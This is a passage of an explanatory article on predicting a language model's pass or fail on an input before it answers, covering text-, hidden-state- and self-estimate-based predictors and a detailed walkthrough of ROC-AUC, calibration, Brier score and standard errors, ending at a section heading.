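# Predicting whether a language model will pass or fail an input before it answers, and judging such predictors with ROC-AUC

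## Predicting pass or fail before a model answers

A pre-generation predictor estimates how likely a language model is to handle a request correctly, before the model starts to answer. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Predicting its failures is useful because they are hard to foresee from the outside and running the model takes time and money. Researchers have built predictors from the wording of the request, the numbers the model computes while processing it, the model's own stated estimate, similar requests with known results, and the records of other models.

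An *input* is one prompt or task, such as a trivia question or a programming exercise. Papers also call it an instance, item or query. The *subject model* is the model whose success is being predicted. The *predictor*, which many papers call an assessor, is the function that scores the input. *Pass* and *fail* are the two possible labels for one subject model on one input under a stated grading rule.

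An average benchmark score is not enough to predict whether a model will pass a particular input. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. For some, fog and winding roads account for nearly all the failures, so a passenger could tell in advance which trips to avoid. For others, no simple rule based on those two features predicts the failures. Predictability also differs from quality, since a model that always fails is easy to predict. For that reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors, ranks pairs of subject model and predictor rather than predictors alone.

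### How an input gets its label

The grading rule for short factual answers is often mechanical. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, mention checking whether the response exactly matches a reference answer or contains it, and treat both checks as stand-ins for what a human judge would accept. Exact match can fail a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and the looser check can pass a response that lists several candidates if one of them is right. A model can also guess the right option on a multiple-choice question, so Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used only open-ended questions. Code is usually graded with unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and compare its results with the expected ones.

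Summaries, advice and tutoring have no answer key, so a person or a second language model scores them, and a cut-off turns the score into pass or fail. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Clotho* as a possible extension of their method, but they chose eight test tasks with unambiguous answers, such as fixing typos, repairing broken data files and finding syntax errors. Most of the other studies also used tasks with unambiguous answers, so there is more evidence for tasks that are easy to check.

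Whether an input is labeled pass or fail depends on both the model and the input. On one task in *Clotho*, adding up only the odd numbers in a list, Google's Gemma 2 9B passed 59% of the inputs, while Mistral 7B passed 8% of the same inputs.

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can pass an input on one run and fail it on the next. Each input therefore has a success probability *s*, the chance that one run ends in a correct answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates *s* as the share of correct answers in *K* runs, with *K* = 5 for the largest model and *K* = 50 for smaller ones. For an input with *s* = 0.5, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.22 with five runs and 0.07 with fifty.

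The rules researchers use to convert a probability into a binary label can give different labels for the same input. The table applies them to an input with *s* = 0.3, assuming independent runs.

| Rule | The input passes if | Chance of a pass at *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled run | the answer is correct | 30% |
| Greedy decoding | the answer is correct when the model always takes its most probable token | fixed: always pass or always fail |
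| Pass@5 | at least one of five answers is correct | 83% |
| Majority vote over five | the most frequent of five answers is correct | 16% if all wrong answers agree, at least 47% if no two do |
| Majority of ten runs | more than five of ten answers are correct | 5% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so a correct answer can win with two votes out of five if the three wrong answers all differ. Yoon and colleagues require more than five correct runs out of ten, so an input with exactly five counts as a failure.

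All binary rules discard information. Under the ten-run rule, an input with six correct runs gets the same label as one with ten, and an input with five gets the same label as one with none. Near the cut-off, the label depends partly on luck. An input with *s* = 0.5 passes in about 38% of repetitions of the ten-run procedure. The choice of rule also changes how well a predictor appears to work. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured their predictors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failing input gets a higher failure score than a random passing one. On mathematics problems, switching the rule from greedy decoding to a majority vote over five answers raised ROC-AUC from 0.68 to 0.85 for the small general model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76 for the mathematics version of that model.

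Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. This makes the labels free of sampling noise, but they describe the model only at that setting. When the model samples, even an ideal predictor cannot foresee every outcome, which limits the ROC-AUC it can reach.

### Three meanings of "before"

Researchers apply the idea of prediction before generation to arrangements that differ in what the subject model has already done.

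In the strictest setup, the subject model is never run on the input. The predictor works from the text alone, or from the text plus results on other inputs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that predicts a subject's success without running the subject. The text is commonly converted into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) produced by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. One OpenAI embedding model that several of these studies use returns 3,072 numbers per text. A simple classifier can then learn which regions of the vector space hold inputs that the subject model tends to fail. Each input requires one call to the embedding model. The method needs no access to the subject model's internals, so it also works for commercial models that customers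 can reach only over the internet. However, a question's embedding is the same whichever model is about to answer it, so everything the predictor learns about a particular model has to come from that model's past results.

A looser arrangement lets the subject model process the input but stops it before the first output token. Current language models consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and each layer updates the vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*, or its activations. The hidden state at the last prompt token is a natural input for a predictor because it can draw on the entire prompt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use this hidden state and search for the most informative layer, while Yoon and colleagues take theirs from about two-thirds of the way through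 the stack.

Reading hidden states requires one pass over the prompt. If the model then goes on to answer, little of this computation is wasted, since the model has to make the same pass to begin an answer. For the test collections in *Clotho*, extracting the hidden states took a few minutes, while generating all the outputs took several days. Hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model's weights, which excludes most users of commercial models.

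The remaining possibility is to prompt the model for an estimate before it attempts the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 Python exercises. They requested a probability of success in one prompt and the solution in a separate one, and used whether the solution passed as the label. This method needs no training data or access to the model's internals, but the model must generate one short extra reply per input.

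A reasoning model writes out long hidden working before it replies, so it could solve the whole exercise there before stating its confidence. The estimate would then no longer come in advance. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the budget for hidden reasoning to zero in this experiment. In another experiment, they asked for a new estimate after every step of a long programming task. Only an estimate made before the first step counts as a forecast here, because the later ones draw on work already done.

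Papers define "anticipative" differently. Zhou and colleagues apply it to any predictor that doesn't use the model's output, including one based on hidden states. *PredictaBoard* applies it to predictors that run before the subject model has seen the input, although the benchmark's rules also allow predictors to use hidden states. "Anticipative" predictors in two papers may therefore have had quite different information.

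### Methods that need the output

The older and larger literature on model confidence estimates it from answers the model has already generated. *Token probability* averages the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. *Semantic entropy* measures how much several answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing and computes how evenly the answers spread over the groups. *Self-consistency* also uses several answers, and takes the share that agree on the most common one as a sign of reliability.

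A model can also judge an answer it has already proposed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) distinguishes this from predicting success before the attempt. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its proposed answer being correct. The prediction made before the attempt is P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model can answer the question, without reference to any particular answer.

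Token probability requires one complete answer per input. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers (ten in the comparison by Yoon and colleagues) and a second model to decide which ones mean the same thing. Both methods use more information than a prediction made before the answer, and Zhou and colleagues concede that deciding after seeing the output is easier. But Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues bar outputs from their benchmark. They want to save computation on inputs that will predictably fail, and they worry that persuasive wrong answers could mislead a predictor that reads them.

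Most pre-generation predictors have to learn from graded examples, which offsets some of the computation they save. *Clotho* uses 500 labelled inputs per task for its main results, on average 5.4% of the collection. At ten runs per input, that takes 5,000 generations before the first prediction. The same number of generations would be enough to compute semantic entropy on 500 new inputs, or token probability on 5,000, and neither method needs labels. Counting generations alone, a trained predictor is therefore worthwhile when there are many new inputs to predict, and human grading raises the number needed.

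### Training a predictor and testing it

A predictor that learns from examples can memorise them, so researchers divide the graded inputs into three sets. They train the predictor on the *training* set and use the *validation* set to choose between versions, such as those using hidden states from different layers. They use the *test* set only at the end, to calculate the reported figure. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo ensure that no input appears in more than one set, and the test inputs stand in for future requests whose right answers nobody yet knows.

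If all three parts come from the same collection, the test shows only that the predictor works on more inputs of the same kind. A harder test uses inputs from a different collection, called *out-of-distribution* inputs. *PredictaBoard* trains predictors on one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions, then tests them both on another part of it and on 5,761 problems from a different benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard.

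The graded inputs should also be new to the subject model, because inputs that were in its own training set can look easier than they are. Lugoloobi and colleagues guarded against this in their coding data by splitting the problems by date, based on when each model was released.

### Where the idea comes from

The predictor thus learns from the individual results that an ordinary evaluation would average into one score. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) generalized this idea. They proposed that every deployed AI system come with an assessor, which estimates the probability of a result from a profile of the system and a description of the new problem.

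A separate line of work began in software testing. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) recorded the activations of image classifiers on their training images and measured how far the activations on a new image differed from them. They called this difference surprise, and found that the classifiers were less accurate on more surprising images. The method was not strictly a forecast, because it used the class the network had assigned to the image. This hardly matters for an image classifier, which produces the activations and the class in a single pass. Stopping early saves much computation only for a language model, which needs a further pass for every token it writes. Feldt and Yoo also co-wrote *Clotho*, which applies the idea to language models. A language model's training data are too large and varied to compare against, so *Clotho*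 compares a new input with inputs of the same task that the model is known to pass.

### What people do with the score

The most direct use of such a predictor is to refuse an input, or hand it to a person, when failure looks likely. Zhou and colleagues report that, with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on data-formatting tasks, rejecting every input with an estimated success probability below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

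Another use is routing, where an operator with several models sends each input to the cheapest one likely to pass it. The software testers have thousands of inputs without known answers and can pay people to check only a few hundred, so they want the probable failures checked first.

These uses require different things from the score. A tester only needs it to rank inputs well, mainly at the top of the ranking. A rule that rejects inputs with less than a 1% chance of success needs calibrated probabilities, and a router needs scores that are comparable across models.

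## What ROC-AUC measures

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a predictor's scores separate the inputs that a subject model fails from those it passes. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of failure. Engineers first used ROC curves to detect radar signals, and psychologists and radiologists later adopted them, according to *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for analysing ROC curves.

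### Building the curve

Suppose a predictor gives each of ten inputs a failure score between 0 and 1, and the subject model then attempts all ten. It fails four (F) and passes six (P). An operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. Each time the operator lowers the threshold to the next score, one more input is flagged.

| Score of the newly flagged input | Result | Failures caught so far | Passes wrongly flagged so far |
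|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | F | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.8 | F | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.7 | P | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.6 | F | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.5 | P | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.4 | P | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.3 | P | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.2 | F | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.1 | P | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.05 | P | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The ROC curve plots the last two columns against each other, with the share of failures caught (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) on the vertical axis and the share of passes wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the operator flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each flagged failure moves the curve up by a quarter and each flagged pass moves it right by a sixth, until it reaches the top right corner.

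A perfect predictor would rank all four failures above all six passes. Its curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top, so the area under it would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to the results, the curve would on average follow the diagonal, and the area would average 0.5.

### The area as a count of pairs

The area under the example's curve consists of six columns, one for each pass, each one sixth wide. A column's height is the share of failures that score above that pass. From left to right, the heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 4/4. The area is the average of these heights, 0.79.

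Comparing the inputs in pairs gives the same number. Four failures and six passes make 24 pairs of one failure and one pass. The failures at 0.9 and 0.8 outrank all six passes, the failure at 0.6 outranks five, and the failure at 0.2 outranks two. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, or 0.79. The two calculations must agree because each column represents the failures that outrank one pass, so the six columns together include every correctly ordered pair once. ROC-AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen pass.

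Statisticians call this proportion the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, and use it to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Hanley and McNeil explained the connection to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982). They traced the pair interpretation to psychological experiments in which an observer gets two stimuli, one with a signal and one with only noise, and picks the one with the signal. The observer's share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so it applies to any predictor.

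A tied pair counts as half a correct pair. If the pass at 0.7 and the failure at 0.6 both scored 0.65, the example would have 19 correct pairs and one tie, so ROC-AUC would be 19.5/24, or 0.81. On the plot, the curve would cross that column diagonally, because lowering the threshold to 0.65 flags both inputs at once.

Ties matter most for predictors with few possible scores. A predictor that outputs only "fail" or "pass" produces a curve with a single corner, and its ROC-AUC is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of passes it doesn't flag. If the example's predictor output "fail" at 0.5 and above and "pass" otherwise, it would flag three of the four failures and leave four of the six passes unflagged, for a ROC-AUC of 0.71. Rounding the scores this way discards part of the ranking. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-point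 scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Counting pairs gave a ROC-AUC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

Some papers predict success and others predict failure, but this choice does not affect ROC-AUC. Switching from failure to success reverses both the ranking and the order that counts as correct, so the same 19 of the 24 pairs remain correct. Reversing only one of the two gives 5/24, or 0.21. An ROC-AUC far below 0.5 on a large test set is therefore often due to a sign error in the code, although a change in the inputs can also reverse the ranking.

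### Rescaling the scores and changing the failure rate

Changing the scores doesn't affect ROC-AUC if their order stays the same. Dividing all ten scores by ten turns 0.9 into 0.09, but 19 of the 24 pairs are still in the right order. The new scores are far too low as probabilities of failure, since they average less than 5% and the subject model failed 40% of the inputs. Because only the order matters, ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing a predictor that outputs a probability with one that outputs a distance between two vectors, without converting either output.

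The failure rate alone does not change the expected ROC-AUC either, because each axis of the plot shows a proportion within one class. With ten copies of every passing input, the example's failure rate would drop from 40% to 6%, but 190 of the 240 pairs would be in the right order, so the ROC-AUC would still be 0.79. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose ROC-AUC for *100 instances is all you need* partly to compare results across datasets with different proportions of passes. *PredictaBoard*, also by Pacchiardi and colleagues, gives a similar reason, as its subject models differ in accuracy.

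They argue that a perfect predictor gets 1 and a random one 0.5 at any failure rate. This is correct, but only for those two values. For a value in between to stay the same as passes are added, the new passes must receive scores like those of the existing passes. Adding six trivially easy passes, each scored 0.01, would raise the example's ROC-AUC from 0.79 to 0.90, so two datasets can give different figures simply because they contain different mixes of inputs.

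### What 0.5 and 1 mean

Random scores give a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average. A predictor that gives every input the same score gets exactly 0.5, because all pairs are tied. In both cases the ranking contains no information about failure.

A predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.5 can still be informative. Suppose two of the four failures had the highest scores, the other two had the lowest, and the six passes were in between. Half of the 24 pairs would be in the right order, so the ROC-AUC would be 0.5, but flagging the top two inputs would catch half the failures with no false alarms. An area of 0.5 means only that failures do not rank above passes overall. The plotted curve would show the pattern because it would run far from the diagonal.

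A small test set can also give a high ROC-AUC by chance. Four failures and six passes can be ranked in 210 orders, and 18 of these place at least 19 of the 24 failure-pass pairs correctly. Random scores would therefore reach 0.79 or more about 9% of the time, so ten inputs are too few to show that the example's predictor works.

Sampling noise in the labels can prevent a predictor from reaching an ROC-AUC of 1. Suppose the inputs' success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each input's label came from a single sampled run. A predictor that knew each probability exactly would have an expected ROC-AUC of only 0.83.

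### Different curves with the same area

Two predictors can have the same ROC-AUC and rank inputs quite differently. Suppose a second predictor ranks the ten inputs in the order P, F, F, F, P, F, P, P, P, P. It also gets 19 of 24 pairs right. A tester who can check only two inputs would find two failures with the original predictor but only one with the second. To find all four failures, the tester would have to check eight inputs with the original predictor and six with the second.

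Robin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared predictors of how 141 patients would recover from a brain haemorrhage, including a clinical grading scale and the level of a protein in the blood. They measured the *partial area*, which is the area under only a chosen part of the curve. In the part with at most 10% false positives, the largest possible partial area is 10%. The scale reached 3.1% and the protein 3.0%, a difference well within chance. In the part where the test catches at least 90% of the patients with poor outcomes, the scale reached 4.3% and the protein 1.4%, a statistically significant difference. The best predictor therefore depends on which part of the curve someone plans to use.

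Hanley and McNeil pointed out that ROC-AUC weights errors on the two classes equally, while a real decision also depends on how common each class is and how serious each kind of error is. They still thought it useful to measure the ability to tell the classes apart separately from those considerations.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

The word *accuracy* can refer to the subject model or to the predictor. The subject model's accuracy is the share of inputs it passes, 60% in the example. The predictor's accuracy is the share of inputs it forecasts correctly, which depends on the threshold. Flagging inputs that score 0.5 or above gives seven correct forecasts out of ten, and raising the threshold to 0.6 gives eight.

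Accuracy is a poor measure of a predictor when failures are rare. If the subject model fails 5% of inputs, a predictor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95% but a ROC-AUC of 0.5. In *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Bradley (1997) compared the two measures for machine learning algorithms and credited ROC-AUC with needing no threshold and not depending on how common each class is.

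*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities agree with observed rates. If a calibrated predictor gives many inputs a 30% chance of failure, about 30% of them fail. A predictor can rank inputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a predictor assigns a success probability of 0.51 to every input that passes and 0.49 to every input that fails. Every passing input ranks above every failing one, so ROC-AUC is 1. But the predicted probabilities are far from the observed success rates, which are 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

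If the subject model passes 60% of the inputs in a test set, a predictor that gives every input a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on that set. But its ROC-AUC is 0.5, and it cannot help anyone decide which inputs to check.

Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than a bad ranking. Suppose a predictor gives 0.51 to every input the model passes and 0.49 to every input it fails. Someone could learn this from a modest number of graded inputs, then replace the scores with 1 and 0 without changing the order. A bad ranking can't be fixed this way, because converting the scores without changing their order leaves the ranking the same.

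The *Brier score* responds to both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (predicted probability − result)²

If we treat the ten failure scores in the example as probabilities, their Brier score is 0.185, where lower is better. Dividing the scores by ten raises it to 0.353 but leaves ROC-AUC at 0.79. Predicting a 40% chance of failure for every input gives a Brier score of 0.24, so the original scores beat this constant forecast and the rescaled ones do much worse.

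The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, both calculated over groups of inputs that received the same forecast. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed rate. The refinement part measures how mixed the results are within each group, and it is zero if every group contains only passes or only failures. At a failure rate of 40%, the predictor that outputs 0.51 and 0.49 separates passes from failures perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.2401, all of it from calibration. The constant forecast does not separate them at all but has nearly the same score, 0.2400, all of it from refinement.

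Brier scores are hard to compare across subject models because they depend on the failure rate. A constant forecast equal to the pass rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 when 40% of inputs fail but 0.05 when 5% do. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that this constant forecast gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1. On this measure, predictors built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, did worse than those built with logistic regression. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration, which ROC-AUC does not measure.

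### How uncertain a figure is

ROC-AUC varies somewhat from one sample of inputs to another, and the standard error describes the typical size of this variation. A test set with 50 failures and 450 passes contains 22,500 pairs. If these were independent observations, the standard error at a ROC-AUC of 0.75 would be 0.003. The actual standard error is much larger because each failure appears in 450 pairs, and a single failure with an unusually low score can put hundreds of them in the wrong order.

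Hanley and McNeil give a formula that takes this overlap into account:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_P − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_F × n_P) }

Here A is ROC-AUC, and n_F and n_P are the numbers of failures and passes. Q₁ is the probability that two random failures both outrank the same random pass. Q₂ is the probability that one random failure outranks two random passes. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil offer approximations that require only A:

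Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For a ROC-AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. With 50 failures and 450 passes, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 1.84 and 36.08. Their sum divided by 22,500 is 0.0017, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.041. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 0.67 to 0.83, so the predictor could be weak or fairly good.

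The same formula shows which additional inputs would help.

| Failures | Passes | Standard error at ROC-AUC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 450 | 0.030 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.022 |

Doubling the passes has almost no effect on the standard error, while adding 50 failures reduces it by more than a quarter. In all but very small sets, the squared standard error is close to (Q₂ − A²)/n_F + (Q₁ − A²)/n_P, so the smaller class usually contributes most of the uncertainty because its denominator is smaller. With 50 failures, even unlimited passes would only reduce the standard error to 0.040. Reports of ROC-AUC should therefore give the number of failures and passes as well as the total number of inputs. If the subject model rarely fails, even a test set of several thousand inputs may give an imprecise estimate.

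The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ become less reliable when the classes differ greatly in size. Swapping pass and fail should not change the standard error, but treating the 450 passes as the class to detect lowers it from 0.041 to 0.031. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the standard error would be 0.036 either way. With 250 inputs in each class, all three calculations give 0.022. For unbalanced sets, estimating the uncertainty from the scores themselves is safer.

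*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a method that does this without assuming a distribution. For each failure, the method calculates the share of passes that the failure outranks. In the example, these shares are 6/6, 6/6, 5/6 and 2/6. For each pass, it calculates the share of failures that rank above it, which is the height of that pass's column under the curve. Both sets of shares average 0.79. If the shares vary widely, the result depends heavily on which inputs were in the test set. The method divides the variance of each set by the number of inputs in that class, adds the two results and takes the square root to get the standard error. For the ten inputs the standard error is 0.18, so 0.79 is compatible with anything from a useless predictor to a nearly perfect one.

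*Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) compares these methods and an older one on thousands of simulated test sets. With continuous scores and at least 25 cases per class, all of them came close to the true variation. When scores could take only a few values, the Hanley-McNeil method tended to give standard errors that were too large, while the DeLong method was usually more accurate. This favours the DeLong method for predictors that output a rating or a round percentage. Cleves used classes of equal size, so the results do not cover cases where failures are rare.

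### Comparing two predictors on the same inputs

Small differences in ROC-AUC between predictors take many inputs to detect. Hanley and McNeil calculated that if each predictor has its own test set, each set must contain 652 failures and 652 passes to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.70 and 0.75, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Researchers usually score both predictors on the same inputs, which makes the comparison more precise. If the test set happens to contain failures that look easy, both figures tend to drop, and much of this shared luck cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

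SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two ROC-AUC estimates. Suppose two predictors have ROC-AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80 on the same 50 failures and 450 passes. Their standard errors are 0.041 and 0.039. Ignoring the correlation gives a standard error of 0.056 for the difference, so a gap of 0.05 looks like noise. If *r* is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.025, and the same gap is just large enough to be significant at the 5% level. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap would miss this, because each interval treats its predictor separately.

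A *paired test* accounts for the correlation. Hanley and McNeil described one for radiology in a second article, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which assumes bell-shaped score distributions. The DeLong method, which doesn't need this assumption, compares the shares that each input receives under the two predictors and estimates the correlation from how closely those shares vary together.

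The *paired bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated sampling. Robin and colleagues describe a version with 2,000 repetitions. Each repetition draws inputs from the test set at random with replacement, by default keeping the original numbers of passes and failures. Every drawn input keeps its scores from both predictors, and the program calculates the difference between their ROC-AUCs. The standard deviation of the 2,000 differences serves as the standard error. Drawing separate samples for the two predictors would lose the precision gained from pairing. The bootstrap is slower than the DeLong test, but it also works for partial areas. If a test set contains several versions of the same question, the program should draw them together because their results are not independent.

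Whether a difference in ROC-AUC is statistically significant depends on how strongly the two curves are correlated, as well as on the size of the difference. When Robin and colleagues compared one ROC curve with smoothed versions of itself, a difference of 1.5 percentage points in area was highly significant, while a difference of 2.4 points was not, because the first pair of curves was more strongly correlated.

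These tests assume that neither predictor learned from the test inputs. When graded inputs are scarce, researchers often use *cross-validation* instead of a separate test set. They divide the inputs into, say, ten parts and train the predictor ten times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. Every input is then used for both training and testing, so the results for different parts are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models constructed to perform equally well on average. A valid test at the 5% level should report a difference in at most 5% of such comparisons. The DeLong test reported one in 21% after one round of ten-part cross-validation, and in 77% when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times and the results pooled. A separate test set avoids this problem, but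 the result still applies only to the two trained predictors, and training the same methods on other inputs could change which one performs better.

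## Predicting from the text of the input

A text-based predictor scores an input without running the subject model on it. To build one, a researcher runs the subject model on other inputs, often several thousand, and grades the answers. A program converts the text of each input into *features*, which are numbers that describe it, and the researcher fits a classifier that predicts the probability of failure from these features. To score a new input, the program computes its features and the classifier returns that probability. Researchers usually fit a separate classifier for each subject model, but Pacchiardi and colleagues share one across models so that a new model needs fewer graded inputs.

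The predictor can be much smaller than the model whose success it predicts. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) trained a small external model on evaluation results to estimate whether a large one would complete a new prompt correctly. The rejection rule for GPT-3 mentioned earlier, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, is one point on a ROC curve. A predictor that gave only this yes-or-no verdict would have a ROC-AUC of 0.72, the average of the 46% of failures it rejects and the 98.5% of correct answers it keeps. So a predictor with only a moderate ROC-AUC can avoid nearly half of the failures, as long as the inputs it ranks as most likely to fail almost always do.

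### What different features capture

The simplest features are word counts. A classifier can learn from them that inputs containing "prove" fail more often than inputs containing "translate", but it learns nothing about words missing from its training inputs. Averaged word vectors reduce this problem. Methods such as GloVe give every word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, so "integral" and "derivative" get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in an input gives the features for that input. Both kinds of features ignore word order, so "Does A imply B?" and "Does B imply A?" have identical features, even if the subject model can answer only one.

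Modern text embeddings reflect word order and context. However, they group texts by meaning, and texts with similar meanings can differ in difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers and multiplying six-digit numbers are nearly the same topic, but a model may pass the first and fail the second.

A researcher can also fine-tune a small language model, training it further on the graded inputs to predict pass or fail directly from the text. The fine-tuned model can learn to use details that a general-purpose embedding captures poorly, such as the number of digits. It can also learn accidental patterns, such as the formatting of a benchmark on which the subject model often fails.

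*VAP3*, an anonymous manuscript, compares some of these methods on trivia questions that a Llama 3.1 model had reworded about nine ways each. Simple statistics, such as how central a question's words are in a network of related words, predicted passes and failures with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 66%, and the manuscript's own method, which also reads the rewordings, reached 69%. That method reached 73% on a second set of questions, but its precision and recall on that set imply that the subject model failed about 77% of them, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate. The manuscript does not report ROC-AUC, which does not reward a predictor for always choosing the more common outcome.

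### How often the input's phrases occur in training data

A model may fail a question because its training data hardly covered the subject. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether phrase counts reveal this. They chose two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the 1.3 trillion tokens of training data are public and few enough to search. For each question, they counted how often each of its sequences of one to five tokens occurs in the data, then averaged the counts for each length. In their example about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, "for the Communist" occurs about 56,000 times and "21, 1848", part of the publication date, about 4,600 times.

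The model was somewhat more likely to correctly answer questions whose phrases were more common. On two collections of general knowledge questions, phrase counts predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of about 0.6, without any information about the answer. They had no measurable predictive value on questions about a supplied passage, which makes sense because the model can find the answer in the passage.

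Exact counts are a crude measure of what a model has learned because they miss paraphrases, and longer sequences are often too rare to count. In one of the collections, 44% of the five-token sequences never appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining counts with other signals, but these included features of the generated answer, so the improvement doesn't apply to prediction before generation. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so the method can't be used on their models.

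### ADeLe: rating what an input demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) replaces the wording of an input with ratings of what a solver needs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) introduced the method. *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, by Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, had earlier used a language model to rate features of tasks, but without detailed scoring guides or scales for knowledge.

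ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five concern knowledge of everyday facts and of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences. The last two are *atypicality*, which measures how unlikely the input is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks or websites, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. A separate number, *unguessability*, gives the percentage chance of error for someone who guesses. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for a good open-ended question.

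The demand scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand or beyond). Each step up is supposed to make a correct answer about ten times rarer among people, so a random group of 1,000 should almost always include someone who can meet a level 3 demand. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

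The language model GPT-4o assigns the ratings. For each scale, it receives the input and a scoring guide that describes every level with three examples. It reasons step by step, then gives a whole number from 0 to 5. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 inputs, with three rating each input, and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. This shows that the ratings are reproducible, but not whether they predict failure.

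### From ratings to a prediction

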